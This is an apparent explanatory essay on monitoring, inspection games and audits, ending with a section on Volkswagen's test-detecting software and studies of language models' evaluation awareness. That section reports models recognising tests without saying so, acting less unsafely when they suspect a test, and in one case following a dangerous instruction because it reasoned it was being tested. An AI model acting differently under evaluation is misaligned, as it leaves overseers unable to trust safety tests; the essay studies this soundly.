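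The small gain in task performance disappeared when more studies were added. The published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), covered 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It still found more stress among monitored workers, and better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less intrusively.

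Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, similarly found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). They also examined counterproductive behaviour, such as theft and deliberate slacking, the outcome most relevant to Thiel and colleagues' argument. Monitored workers did slightly more of it (a correlation of 0.09, or a *d* of about 0.18). That fits crowding out, but we would also expect it if employers monitor the workplaces that give them the most trouble.

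Monitoring may change how people work even if its average effect on performance is near zero. The average can hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Many employers also install monitoring to prevent theft or protect data, and have no particular reason to expect faster work.

### Restaurants where monitoring worked

The best-known success of monitoring comes from American restaurants. Servers can steal in ways that leave traces in the sales records, such as by moving a drink that one table has paid for onto another table's bill and keeping the second payment. In the 2015 paper "Cleaning House", Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that adopted software to detect these traces and report them to managers.

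Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22%. The sums were small, at most a few dozen dollars a week per restaurant. But weekly revenue rose by about 7%, or almost $3,000, far more than the restaurants could have saved by stopping theft. Most of the change came from servers who stayed, rather than from replacing thieves with honest staff.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers one explanation for the extra sales. American servers earn much of their income from tips, which rise with the size of the bill. Once the software made theft riskier, the easiest way for servers to replace some of the lost income was to sell more drinks and desserts, which also benefited the restaurant. Servers may also have thought that managers were now watching everything more closely, or honest servers may have resented working alongside thieves and been happier when the stealing stopped.

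Restaurants adopted the software at different times, so Pierce and colleagues could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. But the timing was not random, and managers who install theft software may make other improvements in the same month. Some servers may also have switched to forms of theft the software was not designed to detect, although more theft would not explain higher recorded sales.

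These servers may have responded differently from Thiel and colleagues' participants because the software produced evidence about particular servers, who could lose their jobs. Another possible reason is that people differ in how much conscience monitoring can crowd out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports on research by James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and others, who distinguish employees who cheat whenever it benefits them from employees held back by goodwill towards their employer. In an experiment published in 2002, the researchers worked with a telephone fundraising company whose callers could earn more by claiming pledges that donors had never made. The company phoned donors to check, and the researchers varied how many of the false claims it reported back to callers.

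When the company seemed to be catching fewer false claims, a significant share of callers made more of them, as Becker's rule predicts. Many others did not change their behaviour. Callers who thought the company treated its staff badly were more likely to take advantage. This last finding agrees with Thiel and colleagues on the value of fair treatment, but the increase in false claims shows that some people need monitoring to stay honest.

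### What people think of the watcher

If control offends people by suggesting distrust, they might mind being watched by a computer program less than by a person, because a program has no opinion of them. In experiments published in 2021, Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking by humans, because they worried less about being judged.

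In three of four experiments that Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, people felt they had less autonomy under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance. In two of the four, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored and evaluated them. People monitored by AI produced fewer ideas. In one of these two experiments, more than 30% of them criticised the surveillance when they could comment, compared with about 7% of those with a human monitor.

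The purpose of the tracking may explain the disagreement. Schlund and Zitek's participants faced evaluation, and people may doubt that a program can recognise a good idea or take circumstances into account. In Schlund and Zitek's largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those told the algorithm would help them improve felt less constrained and were less inclined to resist than those told it would evaluate them. But the job was imaginary, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about what people say they would do. None of this research measured whether workers monitored by an algorithm cheat or steal more.

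*Chronic monitoring for wrongdoing as a signal of immoral character* (Dhaliwal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies of how people judge someone who regularly looks for misconduct at work and confronts it. Participants considered such a person less moral than someone who confronted the same misconduct without looking for it. They suspected that the monitor wanted revenge, wanted to bring others down and assumed the worst of people. They judged the monitor less moral even when the monitor was polite or the misconduct was serious. Participants who tended to monitor others themselves were less critical.

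These studies mostly concern employees who appoint themselves to watch others. People may be more forgiving of an auditor whose job is to look for problems. Still, the results help explain why the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game objected more to a minimum when another player had chosen it. Choosing to check someone reveals something about the checker, and people who dislike what it reveals may feel they owe that person less.

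### When the monitoring stops

Some of the best evidence on the effects of monitoring over several years comes from hospitals. In 2017, Bradley Staats and three colleagues published a study of 71 hospital units that used electronic badges and sensors to record whether each staff member cleaned their hands when they should. Srigley and colleagues had earlier found that staff used dispensers more when an auditor was nearby. Unlike an auditor, a badge monitors its wearer everywhere on the ward.

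Hand cleaning increased substantially after the hospitals began monitoring individuals. Units that were already doing well improved more than those doing badly, which fits poorly with the idea that monitoring mainly harms people with strong reasons of their own. But over the three and a half years of data, compliance peaked and then gradually declined, even while the system was running.

When some units later stopped monitoring individuals, hand-cleaning compliance there fell below its level before monitoring began. If monitoring had only added a temporary incentive, compliance should have returned to that earlier level. Staff may have come to see hand cleaning as something they did because they were monitored, or they may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer considered hand cleaning important.

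Staats and colleagues could not choose at random which hospital units stopped using the monitoring badges. A unit under financial strain, or with a new manager who cared less about infections, might have dropped both the badges and its other efforts to keep hands clean. Compliance would then have fallen even if monitoring had not weakened staff members' own reasons to clean their hands.

If the monitoring caused the drop, a short trial could do more harm than good. Suppose staff clean their hands on 40% of the occasions when they should before a monitoring system is installed, 60% while it is running and 35% after it is removed. A hospital that ran the system for one year would gain 20 percentage points that year and lose 5 in each year afterwards. Unless the old habits returned, the losses would cancel the gain after four years.

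## How to divide limited checks among people and tasks

Few overseers can check everything, so they have to decide what to watch and how much to reveal about that decision. Suppose both trays now have a limit of one, and a nun can watch only one tray at a time from behind a window that hides where she is looking. An extra apple is worth 1 to a child, an extra cookie is worth 3, and the penalty for getting caught is 5. Under Becker's rule, a child won't take an extra apple if the chance that the nun is watching that tray is above 1/5, or an extra cookie if the chance is above 3/5.

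The minimum shares of the nun's attention that the two trays need add up to 0.8, so she can protect both. If she watches the apples 30% of the time and the cookies 70%, the expected penalty is 1.5 for an extra apple and 3.5 for an extra cookie, and a child who knows the odds takes neither. If she announces which tray she will watch, children can take extra from the other without being caught.

| Cost of getting caught | Watching needed at the apples | Watching needed at the cookies | Hidden 30/70 split protects | Announced watch on the cookies protects |
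|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Both trays | The cookies |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | Neither tray | The cookies, but only just |

When the penalty for getting caught is only 3, protecting the cookies alone takes all of her attention, so no split protects both trays. The 30/70 split is now the worst choice in the table, because the expected penalties (0.9 and 2.1) are too small to deter cheating at either tray. With one watcher, a hidden split can protect everything only if the gains from cheating add up to less than the penalty, and here they add up to 4.

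### When to announce the test

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) applied this reasoning to roads and schools. Police who can patrol only part of a road should keep the location secret if the average chance of a fine is enough to slow drivers down. Otherwise they should announce where they will be, so that drivers slow down at least there. A school faces the same choice when it decides how much to tell students about an exam.

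Suppose an exam covers two of ten topics, and a student loses 5 points for each tested topic they don't know. If the school keeps the topics secret, each has a 20% chance of coming up, so learning it saves the student 1 point on average. A student who would give up only 0.5 points to avoid studying a topic learns all ten, while one who would give up 2 points learns none. If the school announces the two topics, both students learn only those two. Announcing the topics therefore increases learning among students who find it hard and reduces it among those who find it easy. In a class with both kinds of student, secrecy produces more learning overall if more than a fifth find it easy.

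Critics of "teaching to the test" are right about the student who learns easily but wrong about the one who finds learning hard, who would otherwise have learned nothing. But the example leaves out curiosity. A struggling student with some interest in the other eight topics might lose it after being told that they do not count.

### The inspection game

The nun's split works only if she keeps to it. After a few weeks without stealing, she may wonder why she spends her lunch watching from behind a window, but if she stops, the children will eventually notice.

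Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through a simpler case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs the company €1.50. (These are round numbers, not Munich's.) A passenger who thinks only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. The company breaks even on checks, and so is indifferent about making them, when 1.5/60, or 2.5%, of passengers dodge. If fewer dodge, checks lose money and the company cuts them, so dodging rises again, while if more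 dodge, checks make a profit and the company adds more. In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers dodge.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. Doubling the fare would double the rate of checks but leave the share of dodgers at 2.5%. Cheaper checks or a higher fine would reduce dodging.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, they should break even. Avenhaus suggested that regular dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that the inspectors did not allow enough for differences between busy and quiet times. Conscience, which the model does not include, could also explain the shortfall. If most passengers would buy a ticket anyway, inspectors will find fewer dodgers than the model predicts.

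Some cheating remains in the game because the company decides on checks as it goes along. If it could commit to checking 6% of passengers whatever happened, dodging fares would never pay. Avenhaus shows in an arms control example that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy in advance can achieve full compliance. But a policy that deters everybody brings in no fines, and a treasurer who judges inspectors by the fines they collect will want to cut it.

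Commitment also fails when the checks run out. The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel said in a talk, summarised by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, that an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only "as long as inspections remain". A restaurant that knows it gets two hygiene visits a year can relax after the second. An inspectorate can avoid this by drawing each week's visits separately, so that a visit yesterday does not make one tomorrow less likely.

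### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

The best field test of hidden and predictable checks comes from Rajasthan, India, where police almost never tested drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in 2010 and 2011 that covered 223 police stations, including 76 controls. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always held their evening checkpoints at the best place, on the best day of the week. Others rotated among all three places on random days. The researchers also randomly varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week.

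During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 35% in areas with rotating checkpoints. In areas with fixed checkpoints, the estimated fall was about 8% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two was significant. Deaths at night fell by 36% with rotating checkpoints, but this estimate is much less certain, and it was not significantly different from the one for fixed checkpoints. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with falls of 17% and 25%, which the results section gives for all the checkpoints together.)

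Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Each additional checkpoint per week at a fixed location reduced the number of drunk drivers caught per night by about 0.5, when the average across all checkpoints was 1.3 caught per night. There was no such decline with rotating checkpoints.

After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint in each area, always at the second-best place. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in the rotating areas than in the control areas. They caught about 32% fewer in the fixed areas, where nobody had checked that road before, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, drivers who met the police on the first road may have assumed that the second was risky too. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn, which suggests that these drivers tried the third road instead.

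The rotating checkpoints changed both place and day, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The police also carried out only about 63% of their assigned checkpoints. But the result fits the nun's example. Drunk drivers who were caught had their vehicles impounded and usually faced a fine of about $50, so even a modest chance of meeting the police could outweigh the convenience of driving home.

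Concentrating police in one place can still work if offenders do not move. In *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026) studied a patrol programme in Uruguay that raised police presence in its target areas by 48%. Robberies there fell by 23%, with no detectable increase nearby. Robbers may move less readily than drunk drivers because they need another place with suitable victims, not just another road home.

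### Workers who respond to checks and workers who don't

Becker's rule treats every child and driver alike, but people differ in how they respond to a lower chance of getting caught. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) found that only some of the telephone fundraisers mentioned earlier cheated more when the company seemed to be catching less of it.

Averages can hide this. Suppose 30 of 100 callers each make ten more false claims a month after the company cuts its checks, while the other 70 do not change. The average rises by three claims per caller, which looks as if everybody has become slightly less honest. A manager who believed that might put all 100 under close surveillance, and risk crowding out the internal motives for honesty of the 70 who did not need it.

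### Checking the result or a stand-in for it

An overseer can check the outcome that matters or something easier to measure that usually tracks it. Olken's engineers dug up Indonesian roads to see how much gravel was in them, which was slow and expensive. Reading the receipts would have been much cheaper, but officials could have faked them.

When a check uses a stand-in measure, people have a reason to improve the number without improving anything else. Schools under pressure over test scores can raise their averages by keeping weak students away from the test. Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2005) examined 41,803 incidents in which schools had suspended two students. Schools always tended to punish the weaker student more harshly, but the gap grew substantially around test time, and only in the tested grades. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob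 and Steven Levitt on teachers who cheated by changing students' answer sheets or giving them the answers.

The pattern in Figlio's data is the kind of warning sign overseers should look for. If conduct changes only at the times and in the groups that count towards a measure, people are probably trying to improve the measured result rather than what it is meant to track. Another warning sign is a proxy measure that keeps improving while an independent test of the same thing does not.

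Checking results directly is also unreliable, because results depend partly on luck. A hospital ward that averages four infections a year will have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance alone, so rewarding wards for a good year would often mean rewarding luck. Sampling the work itself may be better. In another experiment in Rajasthan, researchers sent people to police stations to pose as members of the public and try to register a crime. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) reports that only two of the five reforms tested, training and these decoy visits, had robust effects. However, decoys take up staff time that real victims need, and officers who learn to recognise them can treat them better than anyone else.

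### Announcing that checks exist or what they cover

People can't be deterred by checks they have never heard of, so an overseer usually gains by announcing that checks exist. Announcing their exact scope is riskier. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to work out the best way to spread 20 checkpoints over as many as 120 days:

| Drivers' beliefs about police campaigns | Campaign announced | Best length | Checkpoints on the most popular road | Fall in drunk driving |
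|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected a crackdown to last about three days, so the police needed a long campaign on several roads to convince them it would last longer. Where drivers already know how the police operate, a short, concentrated campaign works better, as long as the other roads also get a few checkpoints. These results come from simulations that rely on a very imprecise estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting the police. The gain from an announcement has not been tested in the field here.

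Chile's government banned the sale of hake for a month to protect stocks. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) found that inspectors reduced illegal sales by fish vendors more when their visits were unpredictable. An earlier version, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide their fish when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. Frequent visits gave vendors more chances to learn the pattern. Sales of frozen hake also became more common among vendors on a predictable schedule, rising from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

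Rising evasion of this kind suggests that people have worked out the schedule. A fall in the number of offenders caught could mean either that people are behaving or that they are avoiding the inspectors. Uniformed ticket inspectors make passengers more aware of checks but are easy to avoid, while plainclothes inspectors deter less and may catch more. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which plainclothes inspections found more passengers without a valid ticket. A transport company that counted only its catches might choose plainclothes inspectors even if uniformed ones led more people to pay.

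Unpredictable checks are also hard to run. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) warns that managers can hardly schedule staff for checks at random times without leaving them idle for much of the day. It recommends having a machine make the random choice, because guards will not choose randomly on their own.

Regular checks are easier to plan and compare from year to year, so an overseer may want both regular and random checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside reviews of companies that develop AI, suggests combining scheduled reviews with extra ones after a material change in risk, and also considers unannounced random visits. The extra reviews rely on the company to report the change that triggers them. Random visits don't depend on the company's cooperation in the same way.

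### Checking everyone lightly or a few people closely

Suppose a manager can check 20 of 100 workers each week, and each worker will cheat unless the chance of a check is above 25%. Spreading the checks evenly gives everyone a 20% chance and deters nobody. If the manager instead draws 60 names by lottery and tells those workers that all the week's checks will fall on them, each has a 33% chance of being checked and none of them cheats. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional bursts of heavy policing can be the best strategy for this sort of reason, even for police who only want to minimise crime. With 30 checks a week, however, the manager could deter all 100 workers by spreading the checks evenly, and a crackdown would increase cheating.

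The manager must also decide how thorough each check should be. Say a quick look at an expense claim takes one hour and detects a false claim 20% of the time, while a full investigation takes five hours and detects it 80% of the time. If the manager has 50 hours for 100 claims, a false claim has a 10% chance of detection with quick looks and an 8% chance with full investigations. Quick looks are slightly better until employees learn what such checks miss. If the detection rate of a quick look falls below 16%, the manager should switch to full investigations.

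Close checks are hard on the few people who get them, especially if the overseer picks those people on suspicion rather than by lottery. The results can also make the targeting look justified, because a department that gets most of the audits will have most of the recorded violations even if it is no worse than the others. An overseer can guard against this by reserving some checks for randomly chosen people outside the target group. If these checks find violations just as often, the targeting is not working.

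### Audits that look back

A supervisor's presence deters misconduct that day, while an auditor who may later check any day of the past year can deter it on all of them, provided that each day leaves reliable records. Zou's satellite data similarly revealed pollution on days when ground monitors took no readings.

One of Avenhaus's models shows when such an audit is enough by itself. Suppose breaking a rule brings in 1 a month, and an inspection at the end of the year is certain to discover it. If the penalty is 15, nobody gains by breaking the rule, since a full year of violation brings in only 12. Checks during the year would only add cost and false alarms. If the penalty is 8, somebody who starts in January comes out 4 ahead. An equally reliable inspection at the end of June would fix this, because a violation could then last at most six months and bring in only 6.

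Real audits miss some misconduct, and people may care little about a penalty that is months away or expect to have left by then. Auditing past conduct also requires keeping records on everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Gaps in these records deserve as much attention as the records. An audit is failing if logs go missing mostly when other evidence suggests trouble, as with the American air monitors that tended to stop on days when poor air quality was forecast.

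### Explaining the checks and hearing objections

Thiel and colleagues' work on fairness suggests that people accept monitoring more readily when the overseer treats them with respect. The agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment disliked control partly because it implied distrust. Explaining the reason for a check can show respect and make the check seem less like a sign of distrust. For example, a hospital can tell nurses that it is counting how often they clean their hands because of an infection outbreak, without telling them when the auditor will come.

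A right of reply also strengthens deterrence by reducing mistaken punishments. In the earlier example, the nun watches the cookies 70% of the time and the penalty is 5, so a child who takes an extra cookie expects to lose 3.5. If she wrongly accuses 20% of the honest children while she is watching, an honest child expects to lose 0.7, and taking a cookie adds only 2.8 to the expected penalty. That is less than the cookie is worth, so the penalty no longer deters the child. If a hearing clears half of the wrongly accused, an honest child's expected loss falls to 0.35, and taking a cookie adds 3.15, which is enough to deter the child again.

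Appeal hearings take time, and some guilty people will talk their way out of a penalty, which weakens deterrence. If reviewers overturn a large share of the decisions about one rule, the rule or the way inspectors apply it probably needs changing. Few appeals may mean that the decisions are sound, or that people think appealing is pointless. The overseer can find out which by having someone else review a random sample of unappealed cases.

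### Measuring what nobody checks

An overseer can't learn from any of these choices whether misconduct has moved elsewhere. That requires measuring some unchecked conduct before and after the checks begin, preferably alongside a similar group that has no new checks. The last checkpoint in Rajasthan provided part of this measurement, because it was on a road that the fixed checkpoints had never covered. In Chile, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to the markets every day to see what vendors did when no inspector was there.

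The fundraising company knew about false claims that it did not report back to the callers, so it could measure cheating among people who thought they had got away with it. Employers more commonly keep two sets of checks, one that people know about and that carries penalties, and one that only measures. If an employer uses the second set to punish somebody, the news will spread and that set will soon stop working as a separate measure. If conduct improves sharply as soon as the measuring starts, people have probably already found out about it.

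Choosing what to measure involves some guesswork. Judging from the multitask model and the Ecuadorian tax notices, the best place to start is other conduct that serves the same purpose as the checked conduct. But this requires the overseer to examine things that nobody had been monitoring, and people may reasonably object.

### Privacy and the panopticon

In the 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a circular prison called the panopticon. The cells ran around the outside, facing a tower in the middle, and blinds on the tower kept the prisoners from knowing whether anyone was looking at them. Because the prisoners would have to behave as though someone were always watching, a few inspectors could control many of them. Bentham thought the same plan would suit factories, hospitals and schools.

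The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous as a warning in his 1975 book *Discipline and Punish*. He argued that people who may be watched at any moment begin to police themselves, so power over them works even when the tower is empty. They cannot see or argue with the watcher, or find out what the watcher has written down.

The objection to the panopticon also applies to the nun behind her window. She spends the whole lunch watching one tray under both the hidden split and the announced one. But the hidden split makes the children behave as if watched at both trays, because they no longer know which one she is ignoring. An overseer who counts only hours of observation will miss this added burden. It matters little at a lunch table, but much more if employees are unsure whether they are being watched when they talk to each other or when they are at home, because they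 may then avoid legitimate activities.

An overseer can limit the harm from unpredictable checks by publishing where they can and cannot happen. The nun might tell the children that she could be watching either tray at any lunch, but never the playground. This deters less, since a child can carry an apple outside and swap it for a stolen cookie. Bentham's safeguard was to let the public into the tower to inspect the inspectors. That would help against cruelty and favouritism, but it would give the prisoners even less privacy.

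An overseer using Bentham's design may also be tempted to save money by leaving the tower empty. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that police could similarly announce crackdowns and never carry them out, but they leave open how well this would work, because drivers would come to expect empty announcements.

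## Automated systems that behave differently under test

Children and nurses behave better when watched because they care what the watcher might do or think. A machine can behave better under test without caring about anything, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years.

### The cars that recognised an emissions test

US regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver runs the car on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that looked for signs of this test in the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, the wheels turn for many minutes while the steering wheel barely moves. If the signs matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. Otherwise, the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate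 the lungs and help to form smog.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. Two were Volkswagens, and both met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road, so a diesel could pass there too.

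The engineers published these results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but the gap remained, and in September 2015 the company admitted to regulators that the software existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of them in the United States, and it said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

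Becker's rule might explain the behaviour of the people behind the software, who presumably expected nobody to check on the road, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the software, which had no interests of its own. Surprise inspections of the laboratory would not have helped. They deter people, who don't know when an inspection will come, but the software only had to detect that a test had begun.

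### Recognising a test, acting on it and mentioning it

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule on purpose, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of internal numbers, first so that the model predicts text and then so that its answers score well. If the answers that score well on test-like questions differ from those that score well on ordinary ones, the model can learn to answer the two kinds of question differently.

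Before releasing a model, developers test whether it refuses dangerous requests and tells the truth, among other things. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or its suspicion that it is. "Suspicion" here describes what a model writes or how it sorts examples, without implying that it has feelings.

A model that can distinguish tests from real use when asked may still behave the same in both. A model may also behave differently in tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Similarly, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran without reporting that it had done so.

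*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on up to 37 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Different experiments measured whether models could spot a test, whether signs of a test changed their behaviour, and whether researchers could control that effect from inside the model. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another.

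### How well models recognise tests

The most direct way to measure whether AI models recognise tests is to ask them. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the request seemed to come from a practical need or a wish to measure the model.

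The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87. Models released later in 2026 probably do even better.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that cannot sort the records when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

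It is less clear what the models are recognising. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated records written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than records written by OpenAI's or Google's models, so writing style affected the ratings. The format of a test may matter too. On an older set of conversations, the best open-weight model that Nayan and colleagues tested scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing.

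Many models seem to recognise a test by its superficial features rather than its purpose. Such features can still be enough for a system to behave differently under test, as they were for Volkswagen's software during emissions tests.

Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. The figure was about 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

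### What models mention and what they leave out

Developers often count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found such mentions in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

To interpret how often a model says during tests that it may be being tested, we need to know how often it says so in ordinary use. If it did so in 9% of all its conversations, whether tests or not, a mention would not help identify a test, but if the rate in ordinary use were close to zero, a mention would be very strong evidence of one.

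Counting mentions can also badly understate recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compare two versions of Claude that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested:

| Model | Mentioned a test unprompted | Identified the test when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

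A developer who tracked only how often models mentioned being tested would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, when recognition had more than tripled. The 45.5% figure could be too high, because the question itself may have prompted some models to answer yes. But if both versions were asked the same question, that prompting would not easily explain such a large rise.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. In each one, a pattern of internal activity separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance, with a score above 0.7 at the best point in the model. Another AI model then searched 3,000 responses from each model to questions from an honesty test for signs of awareness, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The strength of the internal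 pattern barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test (the correlations were all below 0.19).

When Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the internal activity towards the "test" side, three of the four models mentioned tests more often. The pattern can therefore affect what a model writes, even though the text normally shows little sign of it. The test prompts differed from the real conversations in topic and style, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. The researchers reduced this problem by deriving the pattern from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or real use.

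Many models rarely mention tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Such counts depend on what qualifies, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without treating the exchange as one.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models as controllers for a robot arm. Each of the eleven tasks paired an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, somebody asked the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, but the only free space was a child's toy box. In some versions the model gave a single answer, and in others it controlled the robot step by step.

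DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, produced most of the episodes in which a model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. It acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes of this kind and in 39% of its others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Alt points out that if this pattern holds generally, tests in simulation will understate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

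But suspicion may not have caused the difference. Across the models, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer episodes and only 6% of step-by-step ones, while unsafe actions were about twice as common in the step-by-step episodes (43% against 21%). Suspicion was therefore most common where models were safest anyway. An invented example shows how this could produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect:

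| Type of episode | Unsafe when the model suspects a test | Unsafe when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single answers | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| 100 step-by-step episodes | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| All 200 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 66 of 150 (44%) |

Suspicion makes no difference within each type of episode, although the combined figures differ by 16 percentage points. Alt also doubts that suspicion systematically affected the outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and was probably supposed to follow a dangerous instruction, and then followed it.

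That episode suggests that the kind of test a model suspects may matter. A model that suspects a test of its abilities may try to show what it can do, while one that suspects a test of its caution may refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates these two kinds of suspicion and links the first to compliance with requests.

Experiments that change only what a model is told avoid the problem of comparing different tasks. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The drop may therefore not be specific to being watched. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes models more careful.

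In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had found a clearer effect. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they added reasoning about tests, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.

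Both results could be right, since they come from different models and measure different behaviour. Knecht and colleagues' finding is good evidence that stated suspicion often has little influence, but weaker evidence about unstated recognition of a test. Deleting a sentence about tests from a model's reasoning leaves the signs of a test in the prompt, and Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that models can detect those signs without mentioning them.

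### Telling models that somebody is watching

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) reports an experiment closer to the nun's note. Mehta added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a usually reliable user favoured option B. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Mehta measured how often 11 models mentioned the hint in their reasoning, with and without a notice that researchers were monitoring and logging that reasoning.

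The models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of trials with the notice and 20.7% without it. With about 1,900 trials in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, so any average benefit was small. In a follow-up on some of the models, stronger wording raised the rate by at most 6.3 points.

Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. One model, Claude Opus 4, mentioned hints in 15% of trials with the notice and 7% without it. A gap that large would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 comparisons, but across 11 models the chance of at least one such gap is about 10%. Mehta tested the models in December 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

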